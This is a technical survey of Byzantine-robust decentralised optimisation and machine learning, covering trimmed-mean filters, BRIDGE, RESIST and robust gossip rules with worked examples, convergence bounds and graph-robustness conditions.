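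Suppose the inner nodes hold x² and the outer nodes hold (x − 8)². The optimum is 2. Each inner node has only one outer neighbour, so a 1-local attacker could control all 25 outer nodes and make them behave as if they held (x − 8)². Every honest node's minimiser would then be 0, so a safe algorithm must return 0. Since the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases, it returns 0 in both, and the data held by a quarter of the network has no influence on the result.

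In general, the unavoidable error is the distance between the two minimisers times the largest share of nodes that could be bad at once under the F-local bound. In the previous section, four fully linked honest nodes settled at 0 when their mean was 2. Their error equals this minimum, so no filter with the same safety guarantee could have reduced it. Finding the largest possible set of bad nodes is NP-hard, so an operator of a large irregular network may be unable to compute the unavoidable error in advance.

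The attacker can also keep the honest nodes from converging to a fixed value, even though they agree with one another and stay in the safe range. In another example by Sundaram and Gharesifard, five nodes all link to one another. Three hold the function x², one holds (x − 9)², and the fifth is malicious. While the fifth copies the majority's value, the three discard the fourth node's value as extreme, and the honest nodes move towards 0. Once the honest values are close together, the fifth switches to a value above all of them. The three now discard that value and use the fourth node's again, so the honest nodes move towards a point between 0 and 9, and the attacker can repeat the cycle forever.

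All these losses disappear if the honest functions have the same minimiser, because the safe range is then a single point. The second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) covers functions that share at least one minimiser. Any weighted average of such functions is also lowest at that point, so trimming can distort the weights without harm. Machine-learning methods come close to this case by assuming that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution.

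### From one parameter to a million

A real model has d parameters, and the obvious extension is to trim each one separately. Each parameter then stays within the range of its honest values, so the model stays in a box. A stronger guarantee would keep it in the convex hull of the honest models, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The box and the hull are the same for one parameter, but with two parameters the hull of three models is a triangle, which fills only part of the box.

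Filtering each parameter separately can move models outside the hull and make their predictions wrong, even without an attack. Suppose three fully linked honest nodes hold the models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For a certain input, each model predicts the sum of its parameters and the correct answer is 1, so all three models are right, as is every weighted average of them. The nodes then apply W-MSR with F = 1 to each parameter. The first node discards one of the two zeros it receives for its first parameter, averages its 1 with the other zero, and moves to (0.5, 0, 0). The other two nodes do the same with their own 1s. All three models shrink towards (0, 0, 0), which predicts 0. In training, the gradients would pull the models back, but the filter would counteract them.

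Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, asked what it would take to stay in the hull. If each node computes its next value only from current ones and must never leave the honest hull, the network needs at least

n ≥ (d + 2)F + 1

nodes. For d = 1 this is the familiar 3F + 1. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one Byzantine node takes at least 1,000,003 nodes, and tolerating ten takes 10,000,021.

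A two-parameter example shows why. With F = 1, the formula requires five nodes. Suppose there are only four, with the three honest nodes at the corners A, B and C of a triangle, and the Byzantine node sends each honest node that node's own value. The node at A then receives A, B and C. It must stay on the edge from A to C in case B is false, and on the edge from A to B in case C is false. Only A lies on both edges, so the node can't move, and neither can the other two. In d dimensions, F honest nodes at each of d + 1 corners and F Byzantine nodes make a stuck network of (d + 2)F nodes.

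Vaidya also gives an algorithm that works on sufficiently dense graphs. It uses Tverberg's theorem, by which any (d + 1)F + 1 points can be split into F + 1 groups whose hulls have a point in common. At least one group contains no Byzantine value, so the common point must lie in the honest hull. But each node then needs at least (d + 1)F + 1 neighbours. With a million parameters and F = 1, each node would need 1,000,002 neighbours, so the smallest possible network would be fully connected. At two bytes per parameter, each node would receive about two terabytes per round.

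More elaborate protocols would hardly reduce these numbers. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) proves that the minimum number of nodes on a synchronous complete graph is the larger of 3F + 1 and (d + 1)F + 1, which saves only one node in the example. Methods that trim each parameter separately therefore accept the weaker guarantee that values stay within the box.

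### ByRDiE: one parameter at a time

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) avoids the dimension requirement by reducing training to a series of one-parameter problems. For each parameter in turn, the nodes run T rounds in which they exchange values, filter them, and take a gradient step on that parameter alone. The filter, the intermediate rule between MSR and W-MSR, always discards 2F received values, so each node needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours.

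They define a reduced graph as the honest subgraph with up to F incoming links deleted at each node, in any combination. Their condition on the topology is that every reduced graph contains at least F + 1 nodes that each have a path to every other node.

This condition holds exactly when the honest subgraph is (F+1)-robust, which is also the exact condition for Byzantine consensus. If the honest subgraph is not (F+1)-robust, the deletions can remove every edge into each of the two groups that would get stuck under W-MSR, so no node has a path to all the others.

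In the other direction, by a lemma that Sundaram and Gharesifard cite, an (F+1)-robust graph keeps at least one node with a path to all others after the deletions. Let S be the set of such nodes. If S is not the whole graph, no remaining link leads into it, so each member had at most F neighbours outside S before the deletions. Robustness then requires some node outside S to have F + 1 neighbours in S, so S has at least F + 1 members.

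Yang and Bajwa describe efficient checking of the condition as an open problem. Their experiments use Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which each pair of nodes is linked independently with the same probability. They find that these graphs typically meet the condition if nodes have enough links relative to the number of Byzantine nodes. This may not hold for designed topologies, since graphs such as the hypercube have many links and still fail the condition.

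On the data side, they assume that all nodes draw independent samples from one distribution, that the loss is convex, and that training includes a strictly convex penalty on the parameters. Under these assumptions, the honest nodes agree, and with enough data their common model approaches the best possible one. The remaining error is proportional to 1/√N_eff, where N_eff is an effective number of training samples:

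N_eff = N / Σⱼ aⱼ²

Here N is the number of samples per node and aⱼ is honest node j's weight after trimming, taken when the weights are least even during the run. With 40 honest nodes and 30 samples each, N_eff is 1,200 if the weights are equal and 30 if one node has all the weight. The guarantee can therefore be as strong as for training on all the honest data or as weak as for one node training alone, and Yang and Bajwa don't calculate where a given graph falls between the two. The bound is also meaningful only when N_eff is much larger than the number of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks.

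Most of their experiments train a linear classifier to tell handwritten 5s from 8s. Each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of being linked, and the Byzantine nodes send random numbers between 0 and 1. With 50 nodes, 10 of them Byzantine, and 10 to 30 training images per honest node, ByRDiE was more accurate than nodes that trained alone, while plain decentralised gradient descent failed.

In a smaller network of 20 nodes, accuracy and agreement both got worse as the number of Byzantine nodes rose from one to four. With five or more, the algorithm was often unusable, although the classical limit, n > 3F, would allow six. The graphs had too few links, since trimming with F = 5 requires at least 11 neighbours per node and these nodes have 9.5 on average.

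Yang and Bajwa also trained a neural network with three hidden neurons and at most 27 parameters to classify irises, using ten nodes, one of them Byzantine. ByRDiE reached 95% accuracy after an average of 19 passes through the parameters, compared with 17 for centralised training. Plain decentralised gradient descent never reached 95%. The experiment is outside their theory, which covers only convex losses, and the network is tiny.

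### BRIDGE: the whole model at once

With T = 1, one ByRDiE pass over a model with a million parameters takes a million rounds of communication, and each node has to compute a gradient in every one. Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, replaced this with a single exchange of whole models and a single gradient per step. Node j updates all its parameters in parallel, and for parameter k the rule is:

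[xⱼ(t+1)]ₖ = (1 / (dⱼ − 2F + 1)) Σᵢ [xᵢ(t)]ₖ − αₜ [gⱼ(t)]ₖ

Here dⱼ is the number of neighbours of node j, and the sum covers node j itself and the dⱼ − 2F neighbours whose values for parameter k remain after trimming. So a node with seven neighbours and F = 2 averages three received values with its own.

The parallel update complicates the proof because trimming may keep a neighbour's value for one parameter and discard its value for the next. The filtered model therefore need not be a weighted average of the neighbours' models. Slides from Rutgers University, *Adversarial-resilient Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things* (2021), describe the vectors as "breaking" after screening.

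The proof treats each parameter separately. Any Byzantine value that survives trimming lies between two honest values, so the proof can replace it with a weighted average of those two. The update then depends only on honest nodes' values, and the reduced-graph condition guarantees that repeated averaging brings these values together.

Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019) extended the paper under the same title and turned BRIDGE into a framework with four interchangeable filters:

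| Variant | Filter | Minimum neighbours | With F = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | Trimmed mean of each parameter | 2F + 1 | 11 |
| BRIDGE-M | Median of each parameter | 1 | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum: copy the neighbour's model that is closest to its nearest fellow models | F + 3 | 8 |
| BRIDGE-B | Krum to select several models, then the trimmed mean | max(4F, 3F + 2) + 1 | 21 |

The minimum is only the number of neighbours needed to compute the formula. A node with one neighbour can compute a median but has no protection if that neighbour is Byzantine. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only for BRIDGE-T, under the same reduced-graph condition as before.

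They again assume that all nodes sample from the same distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, BRIDGE-T approaches the best model as the amount of data grows. For non-convex losses, the guarantee requires the loss, averaged over the data distribution, to be strongly convex in a region around every point where its gradient is zero. If training starts close enough to one of these points, it converges to that point. The convexity requirement rules out saddle points and flat valleys, which are common in neural network losses, and the theorem doesn't cover how training would get close enough.

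Fang and colleagues also tested BRIDGE on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with convex and non-convex models. They used random graphs in which every node had more than 2F neighbours, and they reported competitive accuracy. In some runs, different nodes held different kinds of data, a case their theorems don't cover.

### Later analyses of the same update

Researchers have since relaxed the assumptions about the loss and the data. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these results and adds new ones. Among those it reviews is REDGRAF, a framework by Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2025) that includes BRIDGE-T with a fixed step size. For strongly convex losses, REDGRAF's error shrinks by a constant factor per round until the nodes reach a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on how far apart the honest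 nodes' own minimisers are, so the nodes no longer need the same kind of data.

The *RESIST* paper points out that for models with many parameters, the REDGRAF theorem for trimmed means effectively applies only if the loss curves almost equally in every direction. Another REDGRAF filter tolerates only a third as many poisoned nodes as trimmed means do on the same network. Its error bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

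RESIST repeats the trimmed averaging several times before each gradient step. This gives the nodes more time to agree and requires fewer gradient computations for the same amount of communication. RESIST is designed for an attacker that controls links instead of nodes and can switch to different links in every round. A fixed set of Byzantine nodes is the special case where the attacker always controls the links that leave those nodes.

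RESIST's convergence results cover smooth non-convex losses and, unlike BRIDGE's, don't require strong convexity near each solution. The nodes approach agreement and a point where the gradient is small, up to an error that depends partly on how much their data differs. If all the data comes from one distribution, this error vanishes as the number of samples grows. Otherwise, Sundaram and Gharesifard's lower bound suggests that part of it may remain however long training lasts.

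Fang, Dixit and colleagues compared RESIST with baselines including BRIDGE-T with a fixed step size. On MNIST, RESIST was about as accurate as the baselines. On CIFAR-10, it withstood several kinds of attack, and more rounds of averaging per gradient step sometimes made it converge faster for the same amount of communication.

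## Robust gossip and its spectral limit

Trimmed averaging keeps each parameter within the range of the honest nodes' values, but the nodes may settle on values far from the honest mean. Keeping whole models in the honest convex hull requires more nodes than the model has parameters. Many machine-learning researchers therefore drop both requirements and ask only that a round of communication bring the honest nodes' models closer, on average, to their mean.

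Gaucher and colleagues formalise this by defining the error as the average squared distance of the honest nodes' models from their mean. An algorithm is *error-reducing* on a graph if, for some fixed r below 1, each round cuts the error to at most r times its previous value, whatever the honest models are and whatever the Byzantine nodes send. Both errors are measured from the honest models' mean before the round, so honest nodes that agree on the wrong model still have a large error.

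A single node may end up farther from the mean as long as the average error falls. Honest nodes that already agree have zero error, so they must not move. The number of parameters doesn't matter, and one of the rules below has a guarantee on six nodes for a model of any size.

### One step on six nodes

In robust gossip, node i works with the differences between its neighbours' models and its own. It combines them with some robust rule F and moves by a fraction s of the result:

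xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + s · F(xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t), for all neighbours j)

If F adds up the differences, this is plain gossip. Among the rules that nodes can compute, the one with the best proven tolerance is CS+ (for "clipped sum"), which Gaucher and colleagues introduced. With unit weights, the Byzantine weight b is a number of neighbours. The node ranks its neighbours by the length of their differences and takes the 2b-th largest length as a threshold. It shrinks every longer difference to that length without changing its direction, then adds them all up. For a neural network, the length is that of the whole difference vector, so a node sorts one number per neighbour instead of sorting each parameter separately.

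Suppose six nodes all link to one another. Five honest nodes hold 2, 5, 6, 10 and 12, whose mean is 7, and the Byzantine node S sends 100 to everyone. With b = 1, the threshold is the second-largest difference. The nodes use s = 1/6, the inverse of the full graph's largest Laplacian eigenvalue.

| Node holds | Threshold | Sum of clipped differences | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35 | 7.83 |
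| 5 | 7 | 17 | 7.83 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 7.83 |
| 10 | 8 | −7 | 8.83 |
| 12 | 10 | −15 | 9.50 |

The node holding 5, for example, computes differences of −3, 1, 5, 7 and 95. It cuts the 95 to 7, adds the differences to get 17, and raises its value by 17/6. The error falls from 12.8 to 2.3, although the honest mean rises from 7 to 8.4. Plain gossip would have put all five honest nodes at 22.5, with an error of 240.

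S can also try to keep the nodes apart by sending a huge negative number to the three lowest and a huge positive one to the other two. They then end up at 4.5, 5.5, 5.83, 8.83 and 9.5. Their mean hardly moves, but they remain more spread out and the error is 3.9. An attacker can shift the honest mean, which causes bias, or keep the honest nodes spread out.

### ClippedGossip and its threshold

Clipping has to balance two errors. A high threshold lets through more of what the attacker sends, and a low one cuts off honest differences. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use a formula that balances them. With unit weights, node i's threshold is

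τᵢ = √( (1/b) · Σ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² )

where the sum covers only node i's *honest* neighbours. For the node holding 5, the squared differences are 9, 1, 25 and 49, which add up to 84, so the threshold is about 9.2.

But the node doesn't know which neighbours are honest. If it included S, the sum would be 9,109 and the threshold 95.4, and S's difference of 95 would pass through uncut. An attacker could always raise the threshold by sending something more extreme. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, object that a threshold that depends on knowing the honest neighbours breaks the basic assumption of the problem. They also say that ClippedGossip is very sensitive to the threshold, and that it is unclear what happens when the threshold is wrong.

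In their experiments, He and colleagues replaced the formula with a rule of thumb based on each node's closest neighbours, which their theorems don't cover. A constant threshold has the same weakness that Zhang and Sundaram found in fixed-distance filters, so the threshold has to shrink with the differences.

### Rules that nodes can compute

Nearest-neighbour averaging avoids the threshold. In MoNNA, the method from *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), each node averages its own model with the closest models it receives and ignores the rest. MoNNA assumes that all nodes are linked. Gaucher and colleagues extend it to sparse graphs as a trimmed sum, in which a node discards the b largest differences and adds up the others. Unlike W-MSR, which trims from above and below, this method trims only by distance. The node holding 5 discards the 100, adds up the other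 differences to get 10, and moves to 6.67, the same value plain gossip would give without S.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) combines removal with clipping. A node first discards its farthest neighbours, up to a total weight of b. It then clips the remaining neighbours, using a ClippedGossip threshold that it can compute because it is based only on those neighbours. With b = 1 and equal weights, clipping has no effect because the threshold is at least as large as any remaining difference, but it can take effect from b = 2.

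Remove-then-clip's computable threshold comes with a weaker error bound. ClippedGossip's bound depends on the weighted sum of squared differences to the honest neighbours, while the remove-then-clip bound depends on the largest of them, so a single honest neighbour with unusual data can determine it. An unknown b is a problem for all these rules. Yang and Ghaderi suggest that the operator start with a low estimate and raise it whenever training fails to converge or isn't accurate enough. This assumes that the operator knows what accuracy to expect, and an attacker could behave well until the estimate is fixed.

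Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, measure distance from the neighbourhood's average instead of the node's own model. Their rule, iterative outlier scissor (IOS), has four steps:

1. Compute the weighted average of all received models and the node's own.
2. Discard the model farthest from that average, but never the node's own.
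3. Recompute the average and repeat until the node has discarded as many models as it expects Byzantine neighbours.
4. Return the weighted average of the rest.

The node holding 5 first computes an average of 22.5, discards the 100, and moves to 7.

Wu and colleagues designed IOS to avoid two faults in rules borrowed from server-based training. One is that the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum can all stop honest nodes from ever agreeing, even when nobody attacks. In their example, six honest nodes form two groups of three, and each node links to its own group and to two nodes in the other. If each group shares a value, that value is always the median of the five values a node compares, including its own, so no node ever changes its value. W-MSR gets stuck in the same way on the eight-node graph, and the problem also affects the median and Krum variants of BRIDGE.

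The other fault is unequal influence. Many rules behave as if each node gave equal weight to itself and every honest neighbour. On an irregular graph, the columns of the resulting mixing matrix don't all sum to 1, so training minimises an unevenly weighted average of the honest losses. In a four-node star, the hub's data would get 40% of the influence instead of 25%. IOS starts from doubly stochastic weights to prevent this.

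An attack as crude as sending 100 flatters the rules that discard outliers. Here is where the node holding 5 goes if S sends it 100, and where it goes if S sends a plausible 0:

| Rule | S sends 100 | S sends 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gossip without S (the target) | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Plain gossip with S | 22.5 | 5.83 |
| ClippedGossip, threshold from honest nodes | 8.19 | 5.83 |
| Trimmed sum | 6.67 | 4.67 |
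| Remove-then-clip | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| IOS | 7.00 | 4.60 |
| CS+ | 7.83 | 5.50 |

When S sends 0, the honest value 12 is the biggest outlier, so the trimmed sum, remove-then-clip and IOS all discard it and keep the false 0. CS+ keeps every neighbour's value but limits how much each one can change the result, which is off by 1.17 in both cases.

### When robust gossip reduces the error

Gaucher and colleagues measure the quality of a rule by a single number, ρ. Write zⱼ for the difference to neighbour j. A rule has quality ρ if its output is always close to the sum it would have computed from the honest neighbours alone:

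‖F(z) − Σ zⱼ‖² ≤ ρ · b · Σ ‖zⱼ‖²

Both sums cover only honest neighbours, and a lower ρ is better. The main theorem states that if 2ρb is below µ2 of the honest subgraph, one round of robust gossip reduces the error at least by the factor

r = 1 − s(µ2 − 2ρb)

provided that the step s is at most the inverse of the honest subgraph's largest eigenvalue. Nodes can't compute that eigenvalue without knowing who is honest, but the whole graph's largest eigenvalue is at least as big, so its inverse is a safe choice. In the six-node example, µ2 is 5 and CS+ has ρ = 2, so the theorem guarantees r = 1 − (5 − 4)/6 = 0.83. The two attacks above left 0.18 and 0.30 of the error.

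The proof compares a robust round with a plain round among honest nodes only. Let D be the sum of squared differences over all honest links. A plain round reduces the total squared distance from the mean by at least s·D. The robust rule adds an error at each node, and by the definition of ρ, the squared errors sum to at most 2ρb·D. The factor of 2 appears because each honest link is counted at both ends.

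These errors do the most harm when they push the nodes apart along the pattern of disagreement that gossip removes most slowly, so they can restore at most s·2ρb·D/µ2. This leaves a reduction of s·D·(1 − 2ρb/µ2), which is positive when 2ρb < µ2.

CS+ has ρ = 2 because of where it places the threshold. It clips 2b neighbours (counting the one exactly at the threshold), of which at most b are Byzantine, so at least b are honest. The Byzantine neighbours can add an error of at most b times the threshold. Clipping keeps one threshold's length of each clipped honest difference, which offsets the Byzantine error, so the total error is at most the combined length of the clipped honest differences. There are at most 2b of these, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 2. If exactly b of the clipped neighbours were always honest, the same argument would give ρ = 1.

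The trimmed sum has ρ = 4. For every Byzantine difference that survives, the node has discarded an honest one at least as large. The error therefore includes both the missing honest difference and the false one, which gives a factor of 2, and squaring this gives 4. ClippedGossip also has ρ = 4, even with its ideal threshold.

Unit weights make b easy to interpret, but nodes must then know the graph's largest eigenvalue to set their step size. Doubly stochastic weights avoid this because a step size of s = 1/2 is always safe. If nodes use the degree-based recipe from the first section, a Byzantine node might lie about its degree, but an honest neighbour of degree d never gives it a weight above 1/(1 + d).

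### Three cliques and the limit for any algorithm

No rule can have ρ below 1. This follows from the other main theorem, in which Gaucher and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, any b and any µ2 ≤ 2b, there is a graph on which the algorithm isn't error-reducing, with algebraic connectivity of at least µ2 in its honest subgraph and Byzantine weight of at most b.

The graph consists of three cliques, groups in which all nodes link to one another. Each clique has m nodes, and every node also links to k nodes in each of the other two cliques. One clique is entirely Byzantine, but the honest nodes don't know which. Every honest node therefore has b = k Byzantine neighbours, and the honest subgraph has µ2 = 2k = 2b.

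Suppose the nodes in clique X hold 0, those in clique Y report 0 and those in clique Z report 10. If Z is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree, so X must not move. If Y is Byzantine, the nodes in Z honestly hold 10 and X ought to move. X receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to stay at 0 in both.

Now let X and Y be honest, with X holding 0 and Y holding 10. The Byzantine clique Z reports 0 to X and 10 to Y. X is in the position just described, so it stays at 0. By the same argument Y stays at 10, so the error doesn't shrink.

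The argument works for any m. With m = 100 and k = 1, the algorithm fails even though each honest node has 100 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. Robustness therefore depends on the number of honest links between the groups that an attacker can set against each other, and a large honest majority in every neighbourhood does not guarantee it.

The theorem limits only the guarantees that can be made from µ2 and b alone, so it doesn't show that every graph with µ2 at most 2b fails. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on another graph property might cover more Byzantine neighbours on particular graphs. They compare this to ordinary decentralised optimisation, where the speed of the best algorithms depends on the spectral gap but the proven lower bounds depend on the graph's diameter.

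The three-clique graph is also an extreme case because a third of its nodes are Byzantine. The classical limit, n > 3F, already rules out agreement there.

Far fewer Byzantine nodes, even just one, can cause failure if the graph is poorly enough connected. He et al. use a dumbbell graph, in which a single link joins two honest cliques of n nodes, and add one Byzantine node with one link to each clique. Clique A holds 0. In the first case, clique B also holds 0 and the Byzantine node simulates a whole clique that holds 1. In the second, B holds 1 and the Byzantine node simulates a clique that holds 0. A can't tell these cases apart, but the honest mean is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so A must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The honest subgraph's µ2 is at most 2/n, far below 2b = 2.

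Neither example shows what happens when µ2 is slightly below 2b and only a few nodes in the whole network are Byzantine. For such a graph, µ2 gives no guarantee, but there is also no proof that training will fail.

### How many Byzantine neighbours each rule allows

The bounds in the two theorems coincide at ρ = 1, where the guarantee would hold for every b that the limit permits. A clipping rule achieves ρ = 1 if it sets its threshold using only honest neighbours, but this again requires knowing which neighbours are honest. CS+ is within a factor of 2 of the limit. In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues called it an open question whether a practical rule can achieve ρ = 1.

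Older analyses are much further from the limit. He and colleagues require b, measured in weights that sum to 1, to be at most a constant times the square of the spectral gap. In the notation used here, this is roughly cb ≤ γµ2 for regular graphs, where c is an unspecified constant that Gaucher and colleagues describe as large. The factor γ makes this condition far stricter on large sparse graphs.

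Wu and colleagues require a rule's output to be very close to the honest average, and the allowed gap shrinks with the square root of the number of honest nodes, |H|. Gaucher and colleagues restate this condition as 8b√|H| ≤ µ2, so the guarantee covers a smaller share of bad nodes as the network grows.

The table applies these conditions to two networks of 100 honest nodes with unit weights. In one, all honest nodes link to one another (µ2 = 100, γ = 1). The other has two cliques of 50, with each node also linked to five nodes in the opposite clique (µ2 = 10, γ = 0.17). The last two columns show the largest number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node that each guarantee covers.

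| Rule | Condition | Complete | Two cliques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal clipping (ρ = 1), equal to the limit | 2b < µ2 | 49 | 4 |
| CS+ (ρ = 2) | 4b < µ2 | 24 | 2 |
| Trimmed sum (ρ = 4) | 8b < µ2 | 12 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, ideal threshold, newer analysis | 8b < µ2 | 12 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, original analysis | cb ≤ γµ2 | 100/c | 1.7/c |
| IOS | 8b√\|H\| ≤ µ2 | 1 | 0 |

Nodes in the two-clique network have 54 honest neighbours each, more than half as many as in the complete network, yet every guarantee falls by a factor of ten or more. For a complete network, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx show in *A Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that the conditions limit the share of nodes that can be poisoned to 1/(2ρ + 1), which is a third for ideal clipping, a fifth for CS+ and a ninth for the trimmed sum.

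The guarantees are weak on sparse graphs because µ2 never exceeds the smallest number of neighbours that any node has, except in complete graphs. To cover a single Byzantine neighbour, CS+ therefore needs every honest node to have at least five honest neighbours, which rules out rings and toruses. For a 10 by 10 torus of honest nodes, µ2 is 0.38, which is too small for even ideal clipping to cover one Byzantine neighbour. These limits apply to the guarantees, and the rules may perform differently in experiments.

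All of these conditions assume that nodes update in step. To stop silent Byzantine nodes from blocking the others, Gaucher and colleagues let each node update once the missing messages have a total weight of at most b. This raises ρ by at most √ρ, so CS+ needs µ2 to exceed about 6.8b instead of 4b.

### Bias builds up over repeated rounds

In a sparse graph, it takes many rounds to bring the honest nodes together, and the attacker can shift their mean in each one. In the six-node example, S sends 100 every time:

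| Round | Honest mean | Spread around that mean | Error from the original mean of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 1 | 8.37 | 0.47 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 8.62 | 0.01 | 2.64 |
| Many | 8.68 | 0 | 2.81 |

The spread vanishes, but the error grows after the first round. Each round's guarantee is relative to the mean at the start of that round, so the guarantees can't be multiplied across rounds. The shifts in the mean get smaller, though, because CS+ lets S move a node only as far as its neighbours' differences allow, and these differences shrink as the nodes agree. The total shift is therefore bounded.

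Let δ = 2ρb/µ2, the share of the tolerance that the attacker has used up, so that δ must stay below 1. Gaucher and colleagues prove that with the largest safe step, the spread after t rounds is at most (1 − γ(1 − δ))ᵗ times its initial value. The square of the mean's total shift is at most

4δ / (γ(1 − δ)²)

times the initial spread. On the complete network with 100 honest nodes and one Byzantine neighbour each, this factor is 0.17 for CS+. On the two-clique network it is 27, and with two Byzantine neighbours it is 480. A single round is still guaranteed to reduce the error on both networks, by at least 10% on the two cliques when b = 1.

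The bound can be far too pessimistic. For the six fully linked nodes, it allows a factor of 80, while S achieved about 0.2 with a slightly smaller step. But the bound correctly shows that more rounds improve agreement, although the mean may drift further. This drift matters most when the graph mixes slowly or the attacker is near the limit.

### From averaging to training

For training, robust gossip replaces the plain averaging in each round of decentralised SGD. The nodes also use *momentum*, so each gradient step follows a running average of the node's recent gradients instead of the latest one. This reduces the random noise from small batches, which would otherwise make honest gradients differ more from one another and let an attacker do more damage.

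*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* proves that this algorithm converges on fully linked networks. Gaucher and colleagues noticed that the proof uses only two properties of the averaging step: how much of the spread remains and how far the mean moves. Both are bounded for robust gossip, so the theorem extends to sparse graphs.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the honest nodes' losses:

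- Gradients change at most at a rate L as the parameters change.
- The noise in a gradient has a variance of at most σ².
- The heterogeneity is at most ζ², where ζ² bounds the average squared distance between a node's true gradient and the mean of all honest gradients.

The loss need not be convex. With several rounds of gossip between gradient steps, the average squared gradient of the honest loss over T training steps is at most of the order of

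(Lσ/√T) · √(δ/γ)/(1 − δ) + δζ²/(γ(1 − δ)²)

The first term disappears as training gets longer, but the second remains and sets a floor below which the theorem guarantees no progress. If all honest nodes sample from the same distribution, ζ is zero and so is the floor. Otherwise the floor rises steeply as the attacker approaches the limit. On the two-clique network, going from one Byzantine neighbour to two makes the floor 18 times higher.

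Each gradient step takes about 1/(γ(1 − δ)) gossip rounds, times a logarithmic factor. On the two cliques, this is roughly 10 exchanges of the whole model with one Byzantine neighbour and 30 with two. With only one round per step, the floor becomes ζ²/(γ²(1 − δ)²), which remains even if there are no Byzantine nodes. Plain decentralised training has no such floor, so the one-round bound is loose.

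He and colleagues had earlier proved that ClippedGossip with momentum converges on non-convex losses, to a floor proportional to bζ²/γ² in normalised weights. In unit weights this is proportional to bζ²/(γµ2), the same form as the floor above when δ is small. The method takes only one exchange per gradient step. The newer theorem mainly extends the range of b and replaces a threshold that no node can compute. Yang and Ghaderi obtain the same floor with a computable threshold, but they keep ClippedGossip's strict condition on b.

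Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for IOS, but their error floor includes the gradient noise σ² as well as ζ² because their algorithm doesn't use momentum, which they suggest adding.

Some floor is unavoidable with heterogeneous data. Yang and Ghaderi cite a lower bound proportional to bζ² for Byzantine-robust distributed learning in general, which is consistent with Sundaram and Gharesifard's result for one parameter. This bound doesn't contain γ, so on a slowly mixing graph it is far below the best proven floors.

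A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good model. The theorem allows training to stop near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction.

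## How the two graph conditions compare

Suppose every honest node has at most b Byzantine neighbours. W-MSR with F = b then brings the honest nodes to agreement if and only if the honest subgraph is (b+1)-robust. Robust gossip has a guarantee if µ2 of the honest subgraph is above 2ρb. Since ρ is at least 1, µ2 must be above 2b for this condition to hold, whatever the rule. Comparing the two conditions on a given network requires µ2 and r, the largest number for which the graph is r-robust. A standard eigenvalue routine finds µ2 in seconds for a graph of a few thousand nodes, but r is much harder to compute.

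### Why r is hard to compute

The definition of r-robustness covers every pair of disjoint non-empty sets of nodes. A graph of 20 nodes has about 1.7 billion such pairs, and a graph of 50 nodes has about 3.6 × 10²³. A computer testing a billion pairs per second would need 11 million years for the 50-node graph.

Better algorithms skip most of the pairs, but none is fast on every graph. Negash and Choi (2020) point out in *Resilient Networking in Formation Flying UAVs* that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more. To prove that a graph is not r-robust, it is enough to give two sets in which no node has r neighbours outside its own set. No short proof is known in general that a graph is r-robust, and most computer scientists believe that problems of this kind have no efficient algorithm. Only r = 1 is easy, because a graph is 1-robust exactly when it is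 connected.

Lee and Panagou (2024), in *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs*, computed exact values for random graphs of up to 40 nodes. Their later paper, *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), states that exact algorithms scale poorly. Faster methods based on sampling, heuristics or machine learning either have no guarantees or work only on certain kinds of graph. An estimate without a guarantee is a weak basis for security, because an attacker needs only one pair of sets that the estimate missed.

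### Bounds from degree and from outgoing links

Upper bounds on r are easy to compute. The value of r can't exceed half the number of nodes (rounded up), the graph's connectivity, or the smallest number of neighbours that any node has. A lower bound is more useful to an operator because it guarantees that the network is safe.

On dense graphs, node degrees alone give a lower bound on robustness. Of two disjoint sets in a graph of n nodes, the smaller has at most ⌊n/2⌋ members. If a member of the smaller set has F + ⌊n/2⌋ neighbours, at most ⌊n/2⌋ − 1 of them are in its own set, so at least F + 1 are outside. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses this to test whether W-MSR tolerates F malicious nodes, and shows that only the honest nodes need that many neighbours. With 100 nodes, the test requires each honest node to have 51 neighbours to tolerate one malicious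 node.

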